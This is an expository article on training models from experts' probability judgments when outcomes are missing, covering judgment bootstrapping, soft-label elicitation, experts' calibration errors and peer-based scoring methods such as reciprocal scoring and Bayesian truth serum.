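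A model of the expert keeps the part of the expert's judgment that it can predict and drops the residual. That part's covariance with the outcome is G·Rₑ·Rₛ, and dividing by its standard deviation, Rₛ, gives a correlation of G·Rₑ.

Suppose G = 0.8, Rₑ = 0.6, Rₛ = 0.7 and C = 0. The expert's judgments then correlate with the outcomes at 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.34, the model of the expert at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and a model fitted to outcomes at 0.60. The model of the expert does better than the expert because it removes the expert's inconsistency, but worse than the model fitted to outcomes because it copies the expert's misweighting of the evidence.

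Correlation does not detect a constant bias, which matters a great deal for probability labels. If a doctor sets every patient's chance of recovery 15 points too low, the correlation with outcomes is unchanged, and a model of the doctor reproduces the error. Goldberg points out that his measure is unaffected by psychologists' differing assumptions about how common psychosis is. The gains in this literature are therefore gains in ranking cases, and they do not show that a model of an expert is calibrated. Modelling does help calibration by removing some of the extreme judgments that came from random error, because the model's predictions vary less than the expert's judgments, by the factor Rₛ.

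### How much the expert's weights contribute

A model of an expert could do well because the expert weights the evidence wisely, or because any consistent formula does well. To test this, Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared models of judges with formulas that kept only the direction of each cue, such as whether a higher test score points to better grades, and used weights he and a colleague had drawn at random. He also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows average correlations with the outcome.

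| Task | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
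| Faculty ratings of graduate students, judged by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights or better, and equal weights did better in every task. The useful expertise in these studies was knowing which cues to look at and which way they point. A developer with a handful of such cues can use equal weights as a simple baseline to compare with a model of the experts. But equal weights only rank the cases, and turning the ranking into probabilities still requires outcomes or someone's judgment.

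Dawes also describes a study in which pathologists coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. The severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the coded features did predict survival. A model trained on the severity ratings would also have predicted survival poorly. When some outcomes are known, it can be better to use experts' observations as inputs than to use their conclusions as labels.

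### Gains by field and criterion

Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) pooled 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. On average, the judges' judgments had a correlation of 0.55 with the outcome, and the models of the judges had a correlation of 0.64. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks from 86 papers, so its averages may differ slightly.

Most of that gain came from people with little expertise. The gain averaged 0.11 for novices, 0.05 for people with some training and 0.01 for experts. The average C was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, so losing the experts' other knowledge in the linear model cancelled almost all they gained from consistency. The models also kept the experts' misweighting. Models of experts averaged 0.51, while regressions on outcomes averaged 0.74 in the same tasks. The 0.74 overstates performance on new cases because researchers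 measured it on the cases they had used for fitting. In Dawes's data on student grades, the same kind of figure fell from 0.69 to 0.57 on new cases.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) left out studies in which judges received feedback, since experts seldom get any in practice. It found an average gain of 0.07 across 52 tasks.

| Field | Tasks | Gain, all judges | Gain, experts only |
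|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Business | 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Education | 6 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Psychology | 9 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Other, including weather and sport | 13 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| All | 52 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The high figure for psychology depends on one study of eight students, whose models gained as much as 0.73. Without that study, the average for psychology is about 0.02. For experts across all fields, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.10, so the data are compatible with no gain.

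Kaufmann and Wittmann also grouped the tasks by what counted as the right answer. The gain was 0.08 for objective outcomes such as sales or survival, 0.07 for test scores and 0.03 for subjective criteria. The subjective group has only four tasks, and their outcomes are opinions, such as one physician's rating of how severe a patient's heart failure is. A gain on these tasks can mean closer agreement with the person who gave the opinion rather than greater accuracy.

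In a second analysis, they corrected for measurement error and other flaws in the studies, and the estimated gain rose to 0.23. The gain was larger for experts (0.22) than for novices (0.17), the reverse of the first analysis. Developers have to work with imperfect measurements, so the uncorrected figures better indicate what modelling will achieve in practice. Armstrong's review is more favourable to models than either meta-analysis. Models were more accurate in eight of its eleven comparisons, equally accurate in two and less accurate in one, but some of its "experts" were graduate students.

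### When the expert does better

Under the lens model equation, an expert outperforms the model when the second term, which the model drops, exceeds G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ), the gain from consistency. In the worked example, this happens when C is above 0.25. The expert had the higher correlation in 11 of the 52 tasks Kaufmann and Wittmann list, and tied with the model in another six.

One reason is that the expert may know something missing from the model's inputs. Armstrong recounts Paul Meehl's example of a broken leg. Anyone at the racetrack can see that a lame horse will lose, but a formula based on past races cannot account for the injury. Karelaia and Hogarth's data fit this explanation. The average gain from modelling was 0.10 when researchers gave judges the values of the cues, but 0.05 when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves and so could pick up other information.

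Experts clearly outperformed their models in only one of Armstrong's cases, in which 116 interviewers rated more than 26,000 Israeli conscripts. The interviewers' overall ratings had a correlation of 0.230 with later disciplinary records, compared with 0.216 for models of the interviewers. Armstrong suggests that the interviewers used a wrong rule, favouring independent-minded conscripts although independence has no obvious link to discipline, and that the models applied it more consistently. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the equation implies that more consistency lowers a correlation only if the rule's predictions correlate negatively with the outcome, and the models' correlation was positive. The interviewers must also have had some useful knowledge that a linear formula based on their six component ratings could not capture.

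The expert may also combine the recorded cues in a way that a linear formula can't represent. Dawes reports a study in which 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms, and linear models of their judgments were right about 72%. But the financial ratios used in the models were very skewed. When Goldberg rescaled the ratios and refitted the models, the share of models that outperformed their officers rose from 23% to 72%, so at least part of the officers' apparent advantage came from a poor choice of formula.

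### Carrying a model to a new population

Expert judgment can also adapt an existing model to a place where nobody has recorded outcomes. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, give the example of an ice-cream chain that has a sales model for its shops in New England and is about to open its first shop abroad. An expert picks a similar New England shop, gets the model's prediction for that shop, and adjusts it for whatever will be different abroad. The chain then trains a new model on many such estimates, and the new model can use information that the old one lacked.

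Hardy and colleagues tested the method on 1,440 online workers in the United States, who were not experts. Each worker estimated the average high temperature in every month for one American city, one city elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern hemisphere. Some workers, chosen at random, could first look at a model's temperature curve for an American city of their choice. This reduced the average error from 14.5 to 9.7°F for American cities, from 15.9 to 12.5°F for other northern cities and from 17.9 to 15.9°F for southern cities.

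For American cities, people would have been more accurate if they had copied the curve they chose without adjusting it. For cities in the Southern Hemisphere, their adjustments made little difference on average, but people who scored in the top tenth on a weather quiz improved greatly on the curve, probably because they knew that the seasons are reversed there. Adjustment therefore helps when the new population differs in a way the expert understands, but it can reduce accuracy when the old model already fits.

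For the bootstrapping step, Hardy and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 monthly estimates for a city and replaced the estimates with it. This reduced the average error by a further 0.63°F for people who had seen a model's curve and by 0.75°F for those who had not, or about 5% in both groups. Smoothing evens out an estimate that is out of line with those for neighbouring months. It does not help someone who forgets that July is winter in Sydney, because their estimates already form a smooth curve, with the seasons reversed. The experiment is also a limited test of training on judgments, since each curve was fitted to one person's estimates for one city and made no predictions for other cities.

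### From linear formulas to neural networks

Both meta-analyses cover only linear models, which are too simple to reproduce most of an expert's inconsistencies. A neural network with more adjustable parameters than there are labels can fit every judgment in the training data exactly, and it would then be no more accurate than the expert on those cases. In the worked example, its correlation would be 0.34 instead of 0.48.

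Goldberg's results show a mild version of this problem even in linear models. For 200 patients from one hospital or clinic, models fitted to all the profiles gained 0.05 on average over the psychologists. Models fitted to smaller samples and tested on the remaining profiles gained 0.04 with 66 profiles, 0.02 with 50 and 0.01 with 33. In a linear regression, the fitted values retain a share of the random error's variance about equal to the number of fitted parameters divided by the number of judgments. With 11 weights and a constant, that share is 6% for 200 profiles and 36% for 33.

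With enough judgments, a flexible network can do better than a linear model because it learns the expert's average judgment for each kind of record, including any skilled nonlinear use of the evidence. The lens model equation still holds if we replace the linear predictions with these averages and the average outcomes for the same records. C then reflects only knowledge from outside the record, so the expert can outperform the network only by knowing something missing from the network's inputs.

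But the network also learns the mistakes the expert makes repeatedly. Suppose a doctor is too pessimistic only about elderly patients with one particular scan result. A network can learn this error exactly, whereas a linear model with separate weights for age and the scan result cannot represent it and spreads it over other patients.

A developer can detect memorized random error without outcomes by testing the network on expert judgments held back from training. An expert's random error on new cases is unpredictable, so a network that has memorized old errors will predict the new judgments less well. Hardy and colleagues chose how smooth to make their curves in the same way, by checking each candidate against estimates left out of the fit. The test cannot detect misweighted evidence, because a network that copies the experts' repeated mistakes will predict their new judgments better.

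## Eliciting probabilities and the errors to expect

How a developer asks for probabilities affects both random and systematic error in the answers. A vague question adds random error because experts interpret it differently, and a poorly chosen list of options can add systematic error by pushing every expert's answer in the same direction.

### Wording the question

A usable question names an event that someone could in principle check. Decision analysts use what Ronald Howard called the "clarity test", which a question passes if a person who knew every fact, including future ones, could answer it without asking what it means. "Will this patient do well?" fails the test, but "If treatment continues, will this patient be living at home in six months?" passes, even if doctors withdraw treatment and nobody ever observes the answer.

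*Efficient Learning with Soft Label Information and Multiple Annotators* (Nguyen, 2014) used a question that is harder to settle. Three clinical pharmacists reviewed 377 cases from heart-surgery patients' records for signs of a dangerous immune reaction to the blood thinner heparin. They rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the evidence indicated that the patient was at risk, then said whether they agreed with an alert. Their average ratings were 51, 59 and 48 when they agreed and 14, 28 and 39 when they disagreed. Nguyen treats the ratings as probabilities and attributes their overlap to inconsistency and poor calibration. But being "at risk" is not a specific event, so each pharmacist may have used a different scale.

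Some questions, such as which of two essays is better, have no factual answer. A developer can instead ask a checkable question about a defined group: "Of 100 teachers at this school, how many would prefer the first essay?" A survey could check the answer, but the label would be a forecast of teachers' opinions, which is useful only if the model is supposed to predict them.

### Fixing what the expert sees

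Experts should not see anything that happened after the moment of prediction. Nguyen's pharmacists saw each record only up to the time of the alert, but the experts in the cardiac-arrest study knew that the patients had died.

A model cannot reproduce expert judgments that depend on information it isn't given. In *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained models on the text of tweets. Some tweets contained videos that the annotators could watch, and the models did poorly when the label depended on the video.

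Experts should also record their estimates before they talk to one another. In the urine-culture data that de Vries and Thierens used, experts rated their confidence from 5 to 10. They discussed any case rated 6 or lower with a colleague until they agreed, and every final rating was at least 6. The discussions may have improved the yes-or-no answers, but they left no label between 40% and 60%, even for patients whose diagnosis was a toss-up.

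### Choosing an answer format

A yes-or-no question needs only one number. With ten possible answers, a full distribution takes nine, and few experts will supply them for thousands of cases. Sugiyama and Uchida (2025), in *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes*, ask which part of the distribution is most worth collecting. They start with a hard label for one class and mix it with a second distribution, A, which contains whatever else the annotator can say:

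soft label = λ × (hard label) + (1 − λ) × A.

They measure the gap between this label and the true probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra cross-entropy that results from using one distribution in place of another. If the chosen class has true probability *p*, the gap that remains at the best possible λ is

(1 − p) × KL(true split among the other classes ‖ A's split among them).

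Adjusting λ can correct the probability of the chosen class, but not how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Sugiyama and Uchida conclude that the most valuable extra information an annotator can give is which other classes are plausible. In their experiments, naming the one or two most likely alternatives improved accuracy even when λ was the same for every case.

This shortcut does not help with yes-or-no questions, which make up most forecasting questions. They have only one alternative, so the remaining gap is zero whatever the annotator says about that alternative, and the quality of the label depends entirely on the stated probability.

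### The CIFAR-10S experiment

*Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* tested a format for more than two classes on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. In an earlier dataset, CIFAR-10H, about 51 people chose one class for each image, and their vote shares served as soft labels. For the new dataset, CIFAR-10S, 248 online workers in the United States each labelled 25 different images. This produced 6,200 soft labels for 1,000 images, or about six per image. The CIFAR-10H annotators had disagreed on most of these images.

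Workers gave the most likely class for an image and its probability. They could add a second class with its probability, and they ticked every class the image definitely did not show. To get more representative answers, the researchers also asked them to consider how 100 other workers might respond. This makes the numbers harder to interpret, since "70%" could be a worker's own confidence or a prediction of the share of workers who would choose that class.

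Workers usually left some probability unassigned. Suppose a worker gives 70% to "truck" and 20% to "automobile". The remaining 10% could be spread evenly over the other eight classes, at 1.25% each. The researchers preferred to spread it only over classes that the worker had not ruled out. If the worker has ruled out all six animals, "airplane" and "ship" get 5% each. When a worker's probabilities already added up to 100% but the worker had not ruled out some of the other classes, the researchers still gave those classes a small share. They then rescaled every label to sum to 100%.

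They compared the labels by training three types of neural network on 7,000 images, changing the labels of only 900. The table shows results from the better of their two training methods, which used one randomly chosen annotator's label at a time. The last column gives the cross-entropy (lower is better) on held-out CIFAR-10H labels.

| What each annotator gave | Annotators per image | Total time per image | Cross-entropy |
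|---|---|---|---|
| One class (CIFAR-10H) | 51 | 92 seconds | 1.29 |
| Likeliest class and its probability | 6 | 77 seconds | 1.32 |
| Two likeliest classes, no probabilities | 6 | 77 seconds | 1.30 |
| Everything in CIFAR-10S | 6 | 192 seconds | 1.28 |

Six annotators using the full format did about as well as 51 who each chose one class. But each judgment took a median of 32 seconds in the full format, against 1.8 seconds for a single choice, so the six needed roughly twice as much time in total. The researchers acknowledge that the advantage is unclear once time is counted. The format makes more sense when qualified people are hard to find than when the main constraint is paid hours.

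The stated probabilities added little. Naming two classes and giving each half the weight produced a cross-entropy of 1.30, compared with 1.28 for the full format. The researchers conclude that probabilities help, but the difference is smaller than the margin of error on each figure, which is about 0.06.

All these scores compare models with human labels. Even in the calibration test, the "correct" class is the one people gave the most weight. If most people mistake a blurry deer for a dog, a model that makes the same mistake scores well. The experiment therefore can't detect errors that most labelers share. CIFAR-10 has its own class labels, which matched the workers' first choice about 84% of the time, but the researchers did not grade the models against those labels.

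### Labels built from disagreement

An easier method is to ask each person for one answer and turn the votes into probabilities. *A Case for Soft Loss Functions* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of doing this. One uses each class's share of the votes. The other uses the softmax function, which replaces each class's vote count *v* with eᵛ and then divides by the sum of these values.

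Suppose five people label a word's part of speech, choosing from 17 classes, and split 3–2. The vote shares are 60% and 40%. Softmax applied to the vote counts gives those two classes 47% and 17%, and each of the other classes about 2.4%. Giving some probability to unchosen classes helped in the two tasks with few annotators, where nobody had chosen the correct class for 11% of items, and softmax raised accuracy by 1.0 and 1.4 percentage points. On CIFAR-10H, softmax has the opposite effect, concentrating probability on the leading class, and it reduced accuracy by 1.1 points. If 50 people split 30–20, for example, softmax gives the leading class more than 99.99%, although the vote shares are still 60% and 40%. Softmax's output depends on how many people voted, so it should not be read as a probability.

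Uma and colleagues also compared soft labels with majority votes and with the reference labels for each dataset. The last three columns show the accuracy of the trained models.

| Task | Average annotator's accuracy | Majority vote | Soft labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech in tweets | 68% | 77.9% | 80.0% | 89.2% |
| Photographs of scenes | 69% | 80.4% | 84.9% | 97.2% |
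| CIFAR-10H | 95% | 65.7% | 66.6% | 65.2% |

Soft labels were better than majority votes in all three tasks. But in the two tasks where annotators were often wrong, models trained on soft labels were 9 and 12 points less accurate than models trained on reference labels. Disagreement among annotators shows where they are unsure, but it can't be used to detect a mistake that most of them make.

Wu and colleagues added information about each annotator. Their main dataset contains 3,221 tweets, labelled by attitude to COVID-19 vaccines. Hard labels weighted by annotators' confidence gave an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, of 73.1. Soft labels based on confidence raised the score to 73.7, and adding second choices raised it to 74.5. Adjusting each annotator's confidence according to how often others agreed with that person raised it to 75.2. On a second dataset, where annotators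 had fewer items in common, the same adjustment lowered the score from 71.1 to 70.4. Wu and colleagues warn that the adjustment can fail when poor annotators agree with one another.

Their soft labels aren't quite stated probabilities either, because annotators rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 60% to 100%. They chose that conversion because it gave the best results. They tested only on items where annotators had been confident and, if an item had several annotators, had agreed. The scores therefore don't show whether the probabilities were right for doubtful cases.

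Singh and colleagues treat the spread of annotators' answers as the truth and measure success by how closely a model matches it. A model that copied every mistake the annotators shared would do well on this measure. They report that soft labels reduced the KL divergence from the annotators' answers by 32% on average, but their results for the three datasets show reductions of 32%, 16% and 13%, which average 20%.

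Researchers in specialist fields also use labels that reflect disagreement among experts. *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* describes a system trained on the differing annotations of an international team of pathologists, and *Capturing expert uncertainty* applies soft labels to volcanic earthquakes.

### Learning from the order of the answers

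Milos Hauskrecht's group at the University of Pittsburgh, where Nguyen did his research, looked for ways to use stated probabilities without trusting their exact values. For each of the three pharmacists, a linear regression fitted to the pharmacist's numerical ratings ranked patients less accurately than models trained on the same pharmacist's yes-or-no answers.

Nguyen's alternative uses only the order of the ratings. If a pharmacist rated one patient 60 and another 40, the model is penalized unless it gives the first patient a higher score. It is also penalized for contradicting the yes-or-no answers. This method ranked patients better than the yes-or-no answers alone for two pharmacists and about equally well for the third, whose average ratings of 48 and 39 barely separated the two groups. Nguyen also tried four ordered categories, from "strongly disagree" with the alert to "strongly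 agree". These helped for all three pharmacists, so a coarse scale may be more useful than a fine one that experts cannot use consistently.

Comparing every pair of cases takes a lot of computation, since 250 cases make 31,125 pairs. Xue and Hauskrecht, in *Learning of Classification Models from Noisy Soft-Labels*, instead sort cases into bins by stated probability and train the model to place each case on the right side of every boundary between bins. The number of bins is the cube root of the number of cases, rounded down, so 250 cases give six bins, five boundaries and 1,250 comparisons. Cases rated 31% and 33% will usually share a bin, so the model does not have to reproduce an order that may be accidental. When Xue and Hauskrecht added artificial noise to housing data, a model that fitted the probabilities directly lost much of its accuracy, while the binned method kept most of its accuracy.

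Consistent distortions do no harm here because they don't change the order of the answers, but turning the model's scores into probabilities still requires outcomes. Nguyen also tested each model against the same pharmacist's answers, so the results measure how well the model predicts the pharmacist's opinion rather than who had the reaction.

### Training experts and repeating questions

Short training can improve probability judgments. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Welton Chang and colleagues report that less than an hour of training made forecasts in a tournament 6% to 11% more accurate, as measured by the Brier score. The training taught people to look for base rates, the frequencies of an event in similar cases, and to average several estimates. The tournament's questions had outcomes, so participants could also learn from their results. A developer whose real questions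 have no outcomes can give experts practice cases with known answers, as similar to the real ones as possible. Paying experts for accuracy is harder without outcomes and requires the scoring methods in the next section.

Repeating some questions measures the random error in each expert's answers. In CIFAR-10S, each worker saw two images twice. About 7% of people changed the class they rated most likely, and the others changed its probability by 6 percentage points on average. If the errors in the two answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation *s*, the average change is 2s/√π, or about 1.13s. A 6-point change then implies a random error of about 5 points. The true figure may be higher, because people may remember their first answer and repeat it.

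Repeated questions can also use different wording. An expert who gives a 40% chance of recovery should give a 60% chance of no recovery when asked later. These checks can expose some systematic errors that identical repeats miss.

### Errors that experts share

Overconfidence is common even among professional forecasters. *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Sandy Campbell and Don Moore, 2024) examined economists' forecasts of figures such as growth and inflation. On average, the economists were 53% confident that their forecasts were correct, but only 23% of the forecasts were.

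People also neglect base rates. In a 1978 study, Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School how likely someone who tests positive for a disease is to have it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a 5% false-positive rate. Among 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones will test positive, along with the one who is ill, so the chance is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, and the most common answer was 95%.

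Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, found similar errors with realistic cases. They asked 553 American practitioners, mostly doctors, to estimate the chance of disease in four scenarios. After a positive test, the median answers were:

| Test and disease | Median estimate | Range supported by evidence |
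|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, pneumonia | 95% | 46–65% |
| Mammogram, breast cancer | 50% | 3–9% |
| Stress test, reduced blood flow to the heart | 70% | 2–11% |
| Urine culture, urinary tract infection | 80% | 0–8% |

The estimates were also too high before any test, so misunderstanding test results cannot be the only cause. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports the same pattern among 414 family doctors in Istanbul. Their estimates were above the range supported by evidence in all six scenarios, which included three cancers and COVID-19.

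When experts share a large enough bias, even a single outcome is a better label than their judgments. If the true chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram is 6% and doctors' judgments average 50%, the judgments have an expected squared error of at least 0.19 as estimates of that chance, compared with about 0.06 for one patient's outcome.

These studies used written scenarios, but an older study suggests that doctors can also misjudge probabilities with real patients. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981), Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead had doctors estimate the chance of pneumonia in 1,531 patients with a cough. When the doctors put the chance at nearly 90%, only about one patient in five had pneumonia on an X-ray. Missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so some doctors may have reported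 how worried they were instead of how likely the disease was.

Stated probabilities also depend on how the question divides the possibilities. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Donald Redelmeier and colleagues described a hospital patient to 52 doctors and asked each to estimate the chance of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying within a year of leaving, living one to ten years, or living longer. Exactly one of these had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164% rather than 100%. In another experiment, doctors considered a woman with abdominal pain. When the list named two diagnoses, they gave "none of the above" a 50% chance. When it named three more, they gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" in the shorter list.

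A developer can therefore change the labels just by adding or merging options. Asking one expert for every option and requiring a total of 100% prevents impossible sums, but the answers still depend on how the list is divided. Developers can check for this effect by giving different experts differently divided lists and seeing whether the answers agree.

Rounding usually does less damage, except near 0% and 100%. If the original estimates are spread evenly, rounding to the nearest 10% adds a mean squared error of only 0.0008. But it turns every estimate below 5% into zero, so a model could not learn which comatose patients fall above the 1% threshold for continuing treatment. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), analysed 888,328 forecasts of world events. They found that accuracy consistently fell when they replaced numbers with the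 broad categories that intelligence analysts use. Nguyen's success with four categories does not necessarily contradict this, because Nguyen measured only how well models ranked patients.

### Where experts are well calibrated

Weather forecasters are the best-known example of well-calibrated experts. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler compared several years of rain forecasts in Chicago with what happened. At almost every stated probability, it rained about as often as the forecasters had said. The forecasters' question passes the clarity test, because it asks whether a rain gauge will collect at least a hundredth of an inch in a 12-hour period. They also had statistical forecasts to start from and learned the answer within a day.

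*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) argues that skilled judgment requires an environment with regular patterns and enough practice with prompt feedback to learn them. A forecaster who makes two rain forecasts a day sees 40 results in under three weeks, while an economist who makes one forecast a quarter waits ten years for as many. Slow feedback may be why economists remain overconfident even though they eventually learn the results.

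Forecasts of AI progress show how well experts predict a new and fast-changing subject. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, about events in the following years. Its 2025 report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, compares their answers with what happened. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that specialists had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three tests of AI systems' mathematics, knowledge and reading. A single underestimate of the pace of AI could explain all four misses, so they are weaker evidence of poor calibration than four independent misses would be. Even so, averaging a panel's forecasts would not have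 removed that underestimate.

Missing outcomes remove the feedback that made the Chicago forecasters reliable. Doctors who withdraw life support, for example, can't find out whether the patient would have recovered. Late outcomes make feedback scarce, so someone who forecasts the effects of policies ten years ahead may see only a few results in a career. Elicited probabilities are therefore most needed in fields where experts have had the least chance to become calibrated. These experts may still be well calibrated on related questions that resolve quickly, but that does not guarantee calibration on the slow ones. A neurologist can learn how reliable early signs of recovery are from patients who wake within days, but learns little from them about patients who might have woken after a month.

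## Scoring and combining experts when nothing has resolved

After collecting probabilities from several experts, a developer still has to find out which experts gave careful answers and combine the answers into one label before training. Outcomes make both tasks easier, though judging the experts still takes time. The blog post *the forecasting proficiency test* estimates that telling skilled forecasters from lucky ones takes about 100 resolved questions. Without outcomes, a developer can only compare the experts with one another.

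### Why a proper scoring rule needs an outcome

A proper scoring rule compares a stated probability with the realized outcome. Without the outcome, there is no score on which to base experts' pay, so they have no financial reason to work out a careful answer.

Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways to reward answers that nobody can verify, and notes that proper scoring still works if each case has only some chance of resolving. Multiplying every expected score by the same constant does not change which report is best. If a hospital can afford follow-up visits for only 5% of its discharged patients, it can pick those patients at random after the doctors have answered and pay the doctors based on their scores for those patients. Lehmann prefers to use outcomes whenever they are available, because the best report then does not depend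 on what anyone else says. However, follow-up cannot show how patients taken off life support would have fared if doctors had continued it.

The simplest substitute for an outcome is another expert's answer. An early computer game, for example, rewarded two players when they typed the same label for an image. Lehmann illustrates the weakness of this method with a photograph of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognizes the species still has a better chance of matching by typing "lynx", because the other player probably won't recognize it. Rewarding matches therefore discourages experts from using knowledge that their colleagues lack.

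### Proxy scoring

Proxy scoring replaces the outcome with an estimate from other experts, such as their average, and then applies a proper scoring rule. If the peer estimate has mean *m* and variance *v*, an expert who states *p* has an expected Brier score of

(p − m)² + v.

The expert cannot affect *v*, so the best report is *m*. If the peer estimate is unbiased, *m* is the true probability.

If the peer estimate is biased, the report with the best expected score has the same bias. In the earlier example, doctors gave an average probability of 30% to patients who recover 45% of the time. A doctor who correctly says 45% is expected to score 0.0225 worse than one who says 30%.

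Lehmann describes one experiment on unlikely events in which proxy scoring produced more accurate forecasts than simply asking for them did, and about as accurate as paying forecasters by their Brier scores did.

### Reciprocal scoring

A peer estimate is more useful if the peers are good forecasters. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong forecasting records into separate teams and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. The method is for questions that will never resolve, such as how many deaths a policy would prevent. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) recommends it for long-range questions about threats to humanity.

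The argument for the method comes from game theory. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Agreement on any of these numbers is stable, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster always does the serious work, and everyone expects serious work to lead to the same number, then only agreement on 500 million is stable.

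This argument shows why forecasters might make an effort, but not why their answer would be correct. Karger and colleagues address correctness with a second model, in which each forecaster receives independent and unbiased information about the truth.

Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using private information. A forecaster who has read an important article that nobody else has seen should ignore it when predicting the other team's median. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

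Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions that would resolve by the end of the month. After exclusions, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They were randomly assigned to one of three incentives. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy against outcomes, another competed to match a panel of 17 superforecasters, and the control group entered a lottery in which accuracy did not matter. Participants gave a median estimate and four other percentiles for each quantity. The table shows the median participant's error in standard deviations from the control group's mean, so lower is better. The control group's median is below zero because some very poor forecasts raise its mean.

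| Incentive | Participants | Error in median estimates | Error in all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Matching the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Matching the outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters, matching the outcomes | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring gave nearly all the benefit of outcome scoring for the median estimates and about two thirds of it for the full set of percentiles. The difference between the two methods was statistically significant only for the full set (p = 0.03).

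The superforecasters in the experiment had an incentive to match the outcomes rather than predict the other group, so their forecasts were anchored to the truth in a way that forecasts about an unresolvable question would not be. Lehmann therefore considers the design closer to proxy scoring. Prizes went only to the five best participants in each group. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that such prizes encourage people to distort their probabilities, because an unusual forecast has a better chance of finishing near the top. Even the group scored on outcomes therefore did not have a strictly proper incentive.

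A second study did use two teams, each with about a dozen forecasters who had excelled in earlier tournaments. In the summer of 2020, they estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under current policies and under 13 alternatives. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Their forecasts of total deaths were much too low. For 2020, the combined median was 280,000 and the reported figure was just under 379,000, though this was near the forecasters' 75th percentile. For 2021, the combined median was about 110,000, and the country had reported almost 317,000 deaths by the end of September.

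Karger and colleagues see the teams' agreement as a sign that the method gives stable forecasts, but agreement does not show that the forecasts are accurate. If the other team's median was near 280,000, a forecaster who expected 379,000 deaths would have earned more by reporting a lower number. Seven of the 19 participants who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than what they believed.

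### Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 the psychologist Dražen Prelec published the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method for questions on which people have opinions but nobody knows the truth. Each person gives their own answer and predicts the share of people who will give each answer. If a share *x* of the group gives an answer and the geometric mean of the predicted shares for that answer is *g*, everyone who gave it scores ln(x/g). People also receive a separate score for how accurately they predicted the shares.

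Suppose all the doctors on a panel predict that 20% of them will answer "will recover", but 30% do. That answer scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, while "will not recover" scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. This encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A doctor who expects recovery will usually think more of the panel shares that view than other doctors predict, and so expect it to score well. The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs, that the group is large and that everyone else answers honestly.

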